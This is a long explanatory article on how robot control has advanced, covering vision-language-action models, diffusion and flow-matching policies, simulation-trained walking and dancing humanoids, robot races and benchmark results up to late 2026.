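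In the more interesting test, Google's robot had to do things that only another robot, a small arm called WidowX, had demonstrated. RT-2 succeeded in 27% of these trials and RT-2-X in 76%. When the team removed the WidowX dataset and retrained RT-2-X, its success rate fell to 43%, so Google's robot had picked up skills from the WidowX recordings.

Pooling robot data did not improve performance with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, where RT-2-X scored 61% and RT-2 62%. O'Neill and colleagues found this unsurprising because RT-2 already benefited from its web training. The pooled data couldn't replace that training, since a 5-billion-weight version that started from random weights scored 1%. They did not test the models on a kind of robot missing from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy can control a kind of robot it wasn't trained on.

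### Why the average of two good movements can be a bad one

More data from more people means more ways of doing the same task, and regression tends to average them, as with the grasp angles for a cross-shaped toy. Suppose an obstacle stands between a robot's hand and a cup. Half of the demonstrators pass it 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. Let $a$ be the sideways position that the network outputs, with the obstacle at zero. Ordinary regression minimizes the average squared error:

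$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+10)^2 = a^2 + 100$$

The loss is lowest at $a = 0$, where the hand hits the obstacle. Passing on the right, as half the demonstrators did, has a loss of 200, twice that of the collision. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help, because the network already minimizes the loss.

RT-1 and RT-2 avoid the averaging by sorting movements into bins, but this rounds every movement. A policy that draws each movement separately may also send the hand left and then right a moment later, so that it jitters in front of the obstacle.

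Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, took a solution from image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Chi's team replaced the picture with a sequence of robot movements. In training, they take a sequence $A$ from a demonstration, choose a noise level $k$ at random and add random numbers $\varepsilon$ of that size. The network sees the noisy sequence, the noise level and the camera images $O$, and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared error of this estimate:

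$$L = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(O,\, A + \varepsilon,\, k) \rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. To act, the policy starts from a sequence of pure noise, $A^K$, and cleans it up step by step:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \text{a little fresh noise}\right)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ follow a fixed schedule that sets the size of each correction. The random starting point and the fresh noise determine whether the hand goes left or right. Because the network removes noise from the whole sequence at once, the movements are consistent with one another.

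Speed was a worry because each decision now takes several passes through the network. Chi's team trained with 100 noise levels but used only 10 steps to run the robot, which took about a tenth of a second on a gaming graphics card. The robot carries out only the first part of each sequence before looking again and planning a new one. In simulation, carrying out eight movements before replanning worked best for most tasks. The policy wavered with fewer and reacted too slowly with more.

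Diffusion Policy's hardest comparison with other methods on a physical robot used a task called Push-T, in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block into an outline and then moves out of the way. After training on 136 demonstrations, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 20% and 0% for the best versions of two earlier methods. A trial counted as a success only if the block covered the outline at least as well as in the worst human demonstration. The policy had trained on this same task, so the result shows that it was precise and consistent, not that it could handle anything new.

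In a side experiment, Chi and colleagues tested the older idea of reusing a classifier's filters. On a simulated precision task, a small vision network gave a success rate of 58% with fixed ImageNet weights, 92% when those weights were adjusted during training, and 94% when it started from random weights, so starting from ImageNet weights had no advantage on this task. The robot data alone was not enough to train a larger transformer well. It reached 22% from random weights and 98% when it started from weights trained on web pictures and captions.

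### π0: web knowledge and smooth movement in one model

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company whose staff included several of the Google researchers, combined the two approaches. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) added 300 million new weights, called the "action expert", to PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion weights, so that it could produce movements. The model receives two or three camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs 50 movements at a time, enough for one second at its top speed.

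In place of diffusion, π0 uses flow matching, a close relative with simpler mathematics. Imagine a straight line from a random sequence $\varepsilon$ to a demonstrated sequence $A$. A point that has covered a fraction $\tau$ of the way is

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves at the constant rate $A - \varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ sees the point and the robot's observations $o$, and learns to predict the rate:

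$$L = \lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

(Black and colleagues print the target with its sign reversed, but the line and the update rule they give only work with this one.) To act, the policy starts from noise and takes ten steps in the direction that the network predicts:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^\tau + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o)$$

The loss is a squared error again, so one might expect the same collision with the obstacle. It doesn't happen, because the network averages over directions from a particular noisy point, and the position of that point contains a clue about which side it belongs to. Suppose that the network has learned the obstacle example perfectly, that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that the random start happens to be 4 cm to the right. The calculation then goes like this:

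| Steps taken | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (cm to the right) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

At first the point is almost pure noise and could belong to either side, so the predicted direction leads towards the middle. By the sixth step, a point 3 cm to the right is much more likely to have come from a right-hand demonstration, so the predicted direction turns to the right. A point that started 4 cm to the left would end 10 cm to the left.

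The training data came to more than 10,000 hours, mostly the company's own recordings of 68 broad tasks on seven robot set-ups. Outside datasets, including Open X-Embodiment, made up about 9% of the mixture. The largest robot needed 18 numbers per movement, and for smaller robots the unused places were filled with zeros. A model like this, trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks, is called a robot foundation model.

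Adaptation meant fine-tuning on 5 to 100 or more hours of carefully chosen demonstrations. Black and colleagues argue that a policy needs both training on broad data and this fine-tuning. Clean demonstrations show how to do a job well but rarely include mistakes, so a policy trained only on them doesn't learn to recover from one. The broad data are messier and contain many recoveries. DAgger had addressed the same weakness of imitation learning by having an expert supply corrections.

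In the company's tests, the model folded T-shirts and cleared easy tables almost perfectly before any fine-tuning, and did far better than two other robot models trained on the same data. The tests used tasks from the training data, with ten attempts at each. A smaller model, with 470 million weights and no web training, was worse at following instructions, but Black and colleagues concede that they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of web training.

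### Homes that the robot had never seen

These earlier robots had not yet worked in strangers' kitchens. Physical Intelligence addressed this in its report on π0.5, published in April 2025. The company collected about 400 hours of data from wheeled, two-armed robots in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other robots and web pictures. Given a broad request like "clean the bedroom", the model first writes itself a short instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the movements to carry it out.

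The company tested π0.5 in three real homes and ran more controlled comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, none of which were in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, laundry in a basket and things in drawers, and made a bed, all without an operator. Testers gave points for each part of a task, so the scores measure how much of a task the robots completed, not how often they finished it.

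To find out how much variety a policy needs, the company trained versions on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. The average score generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 scored about the same on average as a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves. This is the strongest result in the report, because it suggests that an unfamiliar home was no longer much of a handicap for these chores. The robot was not necessarily reliable, since the comparison model made mistakes too. The chores were also mostly picking things up and putting them somewhere.

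Leaving out the data from other robots, or from other environments, made the scores clearly worse. Leaving out the web data made little difference to the chores but hurt performance when an instruction named an unfamiliar kind of object. This fits rather well with the earlier findings that RT-2 learned what things were from web data and that RT-2-X learned what to do with them from other robots' recordings.

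A policy that only imitates will probably not become much faster or more careful than the people it learned from. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts. A second network estimates how much longer the robot needs to finish its task. If the estimate drops from 40 seconds to 25 in only five seconds, the robot has made ten seconds more progress than expected. The training software labels every movement as better or worse than expected, and the policy learns from both kinds, with their labels. When the robot works, it receives the "better" label along with its instruction. During practice, people also took over by teleoperation to show how to recover from mistakes, and these corrections went into the training data.

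By the company's own measurements, this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. The final policy ran by itself, but it had practised each of those tasks specifically, so the gains are in speed and reliability on known tasks.

### A slow network for thinking and a fast one for moving

Large models interpret instructions better than small ones but react more slowly. RT-2 used a large model for everything and could make only one to three movements a second.

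The idea of dividing the work is older than RT-2. In 2022, a Google system called SayCan used a language model to break a chore into steps, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. For cleaning up a spill, for instance, the first step was to get a rag. Separate software then had to produce the movements, which turned out to be harder than planning the steps.

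Figure, a humanoid maker in California, connected the two levels more closely in Helix, which it announced in February 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion weights processes images of the scene seven to nine times a second and passes a list of numbers to a second network. The second network, with only 80 million weights, sets the position of the robot's upper body, including each finger, 200 times a second. The two are trained together, so the list can carry whatever information helps the second network control the robot. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated demonstrations and said that its robots could pick up thousands of household objects they had never encountered, but it did not give a success rate with that claim.

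Google DeepMind divided the work differently in Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025. One model plans in ordinary language and can look things up, such as the local rules for sorting rubbish. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which can also write a short line of reasoning before the robot moves. Google reported that skills recorded on one robot carried over to others, including Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. This goes further than the Open X-Embodiment result, where all the robots were arms with simple grippers, but the evidence again comes from the developer's own tests.

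### Does broad training really help?

Almost every result so far comes from a team that tested its own model, often with ten or twenty attempts per task. Tests this small can mislead even when everyone is honest. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 40 successes in 50 attempts, the range narrows to about 66% to 90%.

Another reason for doubt was that when Black and colleagues fine-tuned several older models on new tasks, the ones with no broad training did best. Pretraining had not clearly helped anyone but the developers of π0.

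In an unusually careful 2025 study, the Toyota Research Institute trained diffusion-based policies on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data, fine-tuned them on individual tasks, and compared them with policies of the same design trained only on the one task. The institute ran about 1,800 trials on physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The order of the trials was random, and the people running them did not know which policy was controlling the robot. A person who knew could easily favor one policy by placing an object a little more helpfully or waiting a little longer before calling an attempt a failure.

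Broadly trained policies that were then fine-tuned generally beat single-task ones, and their lead tended to be larger when conditions differed from those in training. They could also learn a new task with a third to a fifth of the data. Without fine-tuning, however, they had no consistent advantage over a specialist. The benefit of broad training was therefore smaller than one would expect from the demonstration videos, and it was mainly a saving in data. Toyota was testing its own models, so this was still not an outside check, although the blind trials removed one of the main reasons for wanting one.

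### Learning a task from one demonstration

If broad training reduces the data that a new task needs, more broad training might reduce it to almost nothing. In August 2026 two American companies, Generalist and Skild, showed models that attempt a task after a single demonstration. The model takes the demonstration as input, much as a chatbot takes an example in a prompt, and the robot tries to do the same without any change to the model's weights.

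Generalist reports that its GEN-1.5 model averaged a 59% success rate on ten tasks after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds (Bai 2026, *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*). Usually a person holding a pair of grippers records the demonstration, or the robot does so during an earlier attempt. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and ten small updates to the model's weights, the average rose to 83%. The previous model, GEN-1, needed much more data, about an hour of robot data per task in April 2026 according to Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels*, but Generalist claimed a much higher success rate for it, 99%, on repetitive work like folding boxes.

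The company told Bai's outlet and others that it had not designed the model for this and could not fully explain why it works. It also said it had not deliberately put the ten tasks into the training data. But the tasks were not necessarily new to the model, because the data cover more than half a million hours of people handling things and probably include many zips and jar lids.

Journalists have at least seen the robots at work. Wired reporters saw inconsistent results at a demonstration, and the company confirmed the inconsistency, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*. CzechCrunch's *Vědci opustili skvělé kariéry a plní si miliardový sen* describes a two-armed robot that had to open a purse and take out the money. When its right gripper slipped, it used the left one instead, which is good evidence that it was not just replaying a recording.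 However, the tasks were short, and a visit can't confirm the 59%.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, has estimated that robots able to do most tasks in an unfamiliar place when given a simple instruction are three to ten years away, according to a CNBC report cited by CzechCrunch. He named the transfer of skills between tasks as a main obstacle. The one-demonstration models are meant to improve this transfer.

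### General language models at the controls

All of these models trained on robot movements, so it was a surprise when a general-purpose model began to control robot arms well in September 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had tested general models on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a robot arm. The best succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialized vision-language-action model. The general models were better at writing programs for a robot than at choosing its movements.

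OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and people soon had it stacking blocks, slicing cucumbers and painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Astra gives the positions the gripper should move to, whereas SayCan only listed steps for other software to carry out. Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robots, measured success rates of 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 95% for Astra at putting a block into a bowl, its co-founder told Understanding Robots. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of π0.5.

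Astra stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, even when putting a block into a bowl, one of the simplest tasks for a robot arm. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was also slow. When Robocurve had it put a block into a bowl covered with paper, it took seven minutes, while a specialized model took seven seconds. Such pauses do little harm while a block lies still on a table, but a robot that pauses while an object is slipping out of its grip may drop it.

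Researchers disagree about whether one large model will eventually do both the reasoning and the movements. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks it could. Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects specialized models to stay, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on a robot, which needs a fallback when its internet connection fails. At least part of the delay comes from outside the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve test in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With new control software that let Astra send several commands at once, successes rose from 5 of 10 attempts to 10 of 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still very slow for this task, and the computing cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13.

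Humanoids have proved harder than arms. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine general models write programs for a simulated Unitree G1, a small humanoid with three-fingered hands. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task before being tested on new scenes. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and all nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without trouble. Most failures came when the robot had to grasp something. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

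## Why did robots learn to run before they could handle objects well?

In Artificial Analysis's test, a separate controller kept the simulated humanoid on its feet, so the language models could rely on walking to work, but not grasping. Walking matured first mainly because a robot can learn it in a simulator, where it can fall thousands of times without breaking anything. Simulators reproduce a foot pressing on the ground well enough for the resulting policy to work on a physical robot. A hand picking up a sock is much harder to simulate, so most robots still learn such tasks from people's demonstrations.

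### Practising in a simulator

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice. Google's arms could practise grasping for months because a failed grasp did little damage, but a legged robot that keeps falling soon breaks. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues therefore trained ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot, entirely in simulation (*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, 2019). They then copied the finished policy onto the physical robot, a step called simulation-to-real transfer. Nine simulated days of walking practice took four hours on one ordinary PC.

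The team wrote the reward as a list of penalties, mainly for missing the commanded speed and turning rate. Secondary penalties covered high motor torque, fast joint movement, sudden changes in torque, a tilted body, feet that slipped and feet that barely left the ground. If all these penalties apply at full strength from the start, a robot tends to learn to stand still, because standing incurs little penalty. The team therefore started the secondary penalties at 30% of their final weight and raised them during training. They also capped the penalty for speed errors. Without a cap, an untrained robot could do best by falling over immediately, because a fall ended the attempt and stopped further penalties from adding up.

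A policy can do well in a simulator by relying on details the simulator gets wrong. For ANYmal, the worst mismatch was in the motors, which contain springs and gears and respond to commands with a delay. The team recorded the physical motors for less than four minutes and trained a small network to predict the torque they would produce. The simulator then used this network to model the motors. The team also trained one policy with an idealized motor and another with a hand-built model tuned for more than a week. On the physical robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling.

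Measuring the rest of the body exactly was impractical, so the team trained the policy on 30 simulated versions of ANYmal, randomly varying the mass of each part by up to 15% and its centre of mass by up to 2 cm. A policy that can make all 30 versions walk has a good chance of making the real robot walk too.

The physical ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. When it followed random commands, its average speed error was 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best hand-designed controller. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine awkward positions the team put it in, including one almost upside down. The policies controlled the legs without help, but the speed and direction commands came from outside, in some tests from a person with a joystick. Each skill needed its own network, and the walking policy assumed flat ground.

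### Thousands of robots at once

Two years later, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics card (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). All the copies shared one policy, which learned to cross rough ground and stairs in under 20 minutes. Earlier policies for rough ground had needed 12 to 120 hours. In that time the simulated robots accumulated about 820 hours of practice, roughly as much as Google's seven QT-Opt arms had collected in four months.

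The reward in this experiment had nine terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | Closeness to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | +1 |
| Turning speed | Closeness to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | +0.5 |
| Foot air time | Time that each foot spends in the air, minus half a second | +2 |
| Bouncing | Vertical speed, squared | −4 |
| Rocking | Speed of tipping sideways or forwards, squared | −0.05 |
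| Joint motion | Joint speeds and accelerations, squared | −0.001 |
| Torque | Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 |
| Abrupt commands | Rate of change of the joint targets, squared | −0.25 |
| Collisions | Number of knocks to the knees, shanks or sides of the feet | −0.001 |

The weights look very unequal partly because the quantities have different units. For the two closeness terms, an error of $x$ earns

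$$\phi(x) = e^{-x^2/0.25}$$

Suppose the command is to walk at 1 metre per second. A robot that walks at 0.8 scores 0.85 for walking speed, and one that stands still scores only 0.02. If the first robot also bobs up and down at 0.1 metres per second, it loses 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. Nothing in the list describes a gait, yet the policy always learned to trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together.

The training had levels, like a video game. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved up to a harder level, and one that covered less than half the required distance moved down. The height of the steps increased from 5 to 20 cm across the levels. The coefficient of friction between foot and ground varied from robot to robot, between 0.5 and 1.25, and every ten seconds a random push changed each robot's speed by up to 1 metre per second in each direction.

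In simulation, the policy climbed 20 cm stairs almost every time. The physical robot also climbed stairs, but less reliably, because it had to map the ground from laser scans and the map contained errors. The team therefore limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second. They also trained Cassie, a two-legged robot, on the same simulated ground and had to add only one reward, for standing on a single foot.

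### A humanoid outdoors

A humanoid is tall, stands on two small feet and can fall in any direction. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) nevertheless used much the same method for Digit, a 45 kg humanoid made by Agility Robotics. They trained its policy in thousands of simulated environments with random differences in the robot's body, the ground and the delay before sensor readings arrived. A policy that receives late readings responds to where the robot was a moment ago, which can be enough to tip it over.

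A teacher network first learned to walk with access to everything in the simulator, including facts that no sensor on Digit could measure. A second network then learned to walk using the readings that the physical robot would have. It imitated the teacher at first, but the weight on imitation fell to zero by about halfway through training, after which it learned from the reward alone. The Berkeley team had trained its bottle-capping network in a similar way in 2015.

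The second network was a small transformer that took in the last 16 readings and actions, covering about a third of a second. This history contains information about the ground. For example, if the policy sent a command to swing a leg forward and the leg hardly moved, something is probably blocking it.

The team tested Digit outdoors all day for a week, on pavements, running tracks and grass that were not in the training data, and it never fell. They were confident enough to do without a safety frame. Digit had no cameras in these tests and sometimes caught its foot on a step. It then lifted its legs higher and faster until it got over, although its training had included no steps.

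Radosavovic and colleagues also compared their policy with Agility's own controller in the manufacturer's simulator, with ten runs on each kind of ground. Both handled slopes well, but the learned policy did better on steps and much better on loose planks. The team did not test the physical robot on the planks because they feared damaging it. According to *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024), a later policy took Digit along more than four miles of hiking trails in Berkeley, again without vision, whereas robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge nine years earlier had fallen in doorways.

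### Copying recorded dancers

To teach a robot to dance, researchers can use motion tracking. They record a person's movements, adjust them to the robot's proportions, and reward a simulated robot for staying close to the recording. A reward for walking speed will not produce a dance, and writing new reward terms for every dance step would take too long.

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, used a reward with four main terms, for the positions, orientations, speeds and rotation speeds of selected body parts:

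$$r = \sum_{\chi} e^{-\bar{e}_\chi/\sigma_\chi^2}$$

Here $\bar{e}_\chi$ is the average squared error in one of the four quantities, and $\sigma_\chi$ sets how quickly the reward falls as that error grows. If $\sigma$ for position is 30 cm, the position term is 0.89 when the body parts are 10 cm from where they should be, 0.37 at 30 cm, and 0.02 at 60 cm. The team subtracted penalties for jerky movement, for bending joints too far, and for limbs that hit each other. The same settings worked for every movement, so the team could add a new dance by recording it, without changing the reward.

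Long recordings raised another problem, because a robot that practises every part equally gets little practice at the part it can't do. A three-minute dance may contain two seconds of cartwheel. The team divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more attempts near the pieces where the robot had been failing. With this change, policies completed three long recordings in simulation after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training. Without it, they were still failing at the cartwheel, the spinning jump and the balancing after 30,000 rounds.

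A physical Unitree G1 running the policies performed two cartwheels in a row, jumps with a full turn, the Charleston and the moonwalk. The policies ran on the robot's own processor without a remote operator, though a person chose which movement to start. Liao and colleagues report occasional failures but give no success rates for the physical robot. Other groups have worked on the simulator instead. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes ASAP, which makes jumps and kicks more accurate by using data from the physical robot to correct the simulator.

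The best-known performances were at China's Spring Festival Gala, a televised new-year show. In 2025 Unitree's robots walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. In February 2026 they performed martial arts, spins and backflips among human performers without teleoperation, according to Understanding AI (2026). Unitree probably used motion tracking, since the main set of recordings in the *BeyondMimic* experiments was one it had adapted to its own robots.

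### Races against human records

Races give a clearer measure than dances because they have official times and comparable human records. Since 2025, Beijing has held a 21.1 km half-marathon for humanoids every April and the World Humanoid Robot Games every August.

| Event | Best robot time | Control | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, 2025 | 2 h 40 min 42 s | Unclear | 57 min 20 s |
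| Half-marathon, 2026 | 50 min 26 s | Autonomous | 57 min 20 s |
| Half-marathon, 2026 | 48 min 19 s | Remote control | 57 min 20 s |
| 100 metres, 2025 | 21.5 s | Unclear | 9.58 s |
| 100 metres, 2026 | 8.64 s | Unclear | 9.58 s |

Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda set the current half-marathon record in Lisbon in March 2026, as Yang and Li (2026) note in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*. The fastest robot, a remote-controlled machine from the phone maker Honor, finished in 48:19 but did not win. To encourage autonomy, the organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to CGTN (2026). This raised its time to about 57:59, and the title went to another Honor robot that steered itself. The second- and third-placed robots also navigated autonomously, Fortune (2026) reports.

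The winner hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint, and staff had to adjust it before it could finish, according to China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon*.

The rest of the field had also improved. In 2025 only six of 20 teams finished, according to UNB (2026), though Smithsonian Magazine reports 21 starters. In 2026, 47 of 102 teams finished, 18 with autonomous robots and 29 with remote-controlled ones, according to official data in Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*. UNB reports that about 40% of the teams entered autonomous robots. On those figures, roughly 44% of the autonomous robots finished, compared with 48% of the others, so running without an operator seems to have reduced a robot's chance of finishing only slightly.

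Usain Bolt set the current human record for the 100 metres in 2009. On the opening day of the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran the distance in 9.39 seconds, compared with a best of 21.5 the year before, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing*. It then ran 8.86 in the semifinal and 8.64 in the final, as the Associated Press reported in *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

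It is less clear how autonomous the sprinters were. Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, was quoted by SBS as saying that more than 40% of the events required full autonomy, but it is unclear whether the sprint was one of them. Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* notes that Reuters's report on the semifinal gave neither the degree of autonomy nor the timing method. According to Live Science (2026), the robots raced in their own categories and conditions, so their times do not replace any human record.

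Race times depend on a robot's hardware as well as its control policy. Honor's half-marathon robot had legs about 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system, an engineer from the company told PBS (2026). Better motors and cooling could account for a good part of the improvement. Still, the winner of the 2026 half-marathon averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, which is faster than the human record for that distance. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers were asked when a robot would beat people over 5 km.

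### Why simulation helps hands less

Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that for a dancing robot, "the floor doesn't do anything". A floor stays in place and doesn't change shape when someone steps on it. The simulators that trained ANYmal and Digit treated the robot and the ground as rigid bodies, which is nearly true for both. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to a hand, and a towel can fold in many ways. Simulating these objects accurately takes much more computation, and someone first has to measure how each one bends, slides and tears.

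Friction illustrates why random variation works better for feet. Suppose that a gripper holds a jar between two fingers, each pressing with force $N$. If the jar has mass $m$, gravity is $g$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the jar stays up as long as

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

A 400-gram jar weighs about 3.9 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 1.25, the top of the range used for ANYmal's feet, each of two fingers has to press with at least 1.6 newtons to hold it. With a coefficient of 0.5, each needs 3.9 newtons. A policy trained on the whole range can squeeze with 10 newtons every time without harming the glass, just as a walking policy can take short, firm steps that work on almost any ground. But 10 newtons may bruise a ripe peach, and 2 may let it slip. No single cautious grip works for every peach, so the robot has to find out how slippery each one is while holding it.

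People handle objects by touch, and robots have very little sense of touch. Ludovic Righetti of New York University told the Hindustan Times that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but are still far less sensitive than human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand. Cameras partly make up for this. An interview in Scientific American describes a robot that judged how hard it was pressing a knife into bread by watching the knife and the bread bend, which worked better than the interviewee had expected.

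Handling objects also takes more precision than running. If a runner's foot lands two centimetres to one side, the next step can correct it, but a gripper that is two centimetres off may miss the handle of a cup or knock the cup over. In the Berkeley experiments of 2015, errors of about a centimetre were enough to make the robot fail at the shape-sorting cube.

It is also harder to design a reward for handling objects than for walking. A simulator can measure a robot's speed at every moment, so a walking policy gets feedback on every step, and the same nine reward terms work on grass, gravel and stairs. For folding a shirt, someone has to build a simulated shirt, decide how to score a half-folded one, and then start again for the next chore. Motion tracking avoids this work for dances because the recording shows almost everything the robot has to copy, but a recording of someone peeling an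 orange doesn't show how hard their fingers press.

Most developers of household robots therefore use demonstrations, which people have to record in real time. π0 learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Simulated ANYmals would accumulate that much practice in about four hours at the speed of the 2021 experiment.

### The hand that solved a Rubik's Cube

Simulation can work for hands too. In 2019 OpenAI trained a policy for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, and the physical hand then turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube until it was solved. The training software randomly varied properties such as the cube's size and friction, and widened the range of variation as the policy improved. The robot often kept going when people poked the cube or tied some of the hand's fingers together.

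OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube was 15 turns from a solution, and in 20% when it was 26 turns away. It usually failed by dropping the cube. An ordinary program, not the policy, worked out which faces to turn. In the version with these success rates, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces, so the cameras only had to track the cube's position.

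Training took several months, according to Rudin and colleagues, and covered only one object, a hard plastic cube whose shape the simulator knew in advance. The hand never had to pick the cube up or put it down. The experiment showed that contact between fingers and an object can be simulated, but few household chores would justify months of training for a single object.

### The "blind gymnast" objection

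Jim Fan, the director of robotics at Nvidia, compares acrobatic robots to a blind gymnast performing a practised routine, which looks impressive until a kerb, a wall or a small child gets in the way, according to the Hindustan Times. On this view, a backflip is poor evidence that a robot could do useful work, because such work mostly consists of responding to things in unexpected places. Speakers at a Fortune conference in December 2025 also warned against being dazzled by acrobatics, as Gordon (2025) reports in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*.

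The sprint final in Beijing fits Fan's description. Several robots, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, staff used fire extinguishers on some that gave off sparks, and almost all of them left on stretchers, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra lowers 100 meter record again to 8.64 seconds*. The same objection applies to motion tracking, because the policy is designed to follow a fixed recording. Liao and colleagues themselves write that policies trained by reinforcement learning often behave erratically in situations outside their training.

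Fan's objection applies less well to walking. Digit had no cameras, yet it recovered from steps it had never encountered in training. The autonomous robots in the half-marathon had to follow a 21 km course. Engineers can also add kerbs and other trip hazards to the simulator, but this prepares a robot only for the hazards they thought to include.

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao and colleagues also tried to go beyond fixed routines. They trained a diffusion model on the movements of many tracking policies, and with it the G1 could walk to a chosen point, follow a joystick and steer around obstacles without retraining. However, the robot got the obstacles' positions from a motion-capture system in the laboratory rather than seeing them itself.

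## How much better have robots become at the same tasks?

Each result in this table was a step forward when it appeared. The last column gives what the system had not met in training.

| Date | What the system did | Result | What was new to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet labelled photographs | 15.3% errors | Photographs, but not labels |
| 2015 | DRC-HUBO finished the DARPA course, with operators | 44 min 28 s | One surprise task |
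| 2015 | Baxter picked single objects off a table | 66% success | Objects |
| 2018 | QT-Opt arms picked objects out of a bin | 96% success | Objects |
| 2019 | OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube from 15 turns away | 60% success | The physical world, after training in simulation |
| 2022 | RT-1 followed written instructions | 59% success | Kitchens and counter surfaces |
| 2023 | RT-2 followed written instructions | 62% success | Objects, backgrounds and surroundings |
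| April 2025 | π0.5 tidied real homes | 3 homes | Rooms and objects |
| April 2026 | Honor's humanoid ran a half-marathon by itself | 50 min 26 s | Unclear |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 folded boxes | 99% success | Nothing, as far as the developer reports |
| August 2026 | GEN-1.5 tried tasks after one demonstration | 59% success | Possibly the tasks |

The success rates don't rise steadily down the table, because researchers moved on to harder tasks once the easier ones worked. A success rate for lifting any object out of a bin can't be directly compared with one for following an instruction in an unfamiliar kitchen. Measuring progress requires results on the same task from several dates, and folding laundry has one of the longest records.

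### Folding laundry, 2010 to 2026

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at Berkeley had a PR2 robot fold towels it had never handled. The robot picked a crumpled towel off a table and turned it in front of its cameras while hand-written software searched the edges for corners. Once it held two neighbouring corners, it spread the towel out and folded it in a fixed sequence. It succeeded in all 50 trials without help, but took an average of 1,478 seconds, or almost 25 minutes, per towel.

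Robots' success rate at laundry is slightly lower than it was in 2010, but the Berkeley method used then depended on finding the corners of a rectangle, so it could not be applied directly to a T-shirt.

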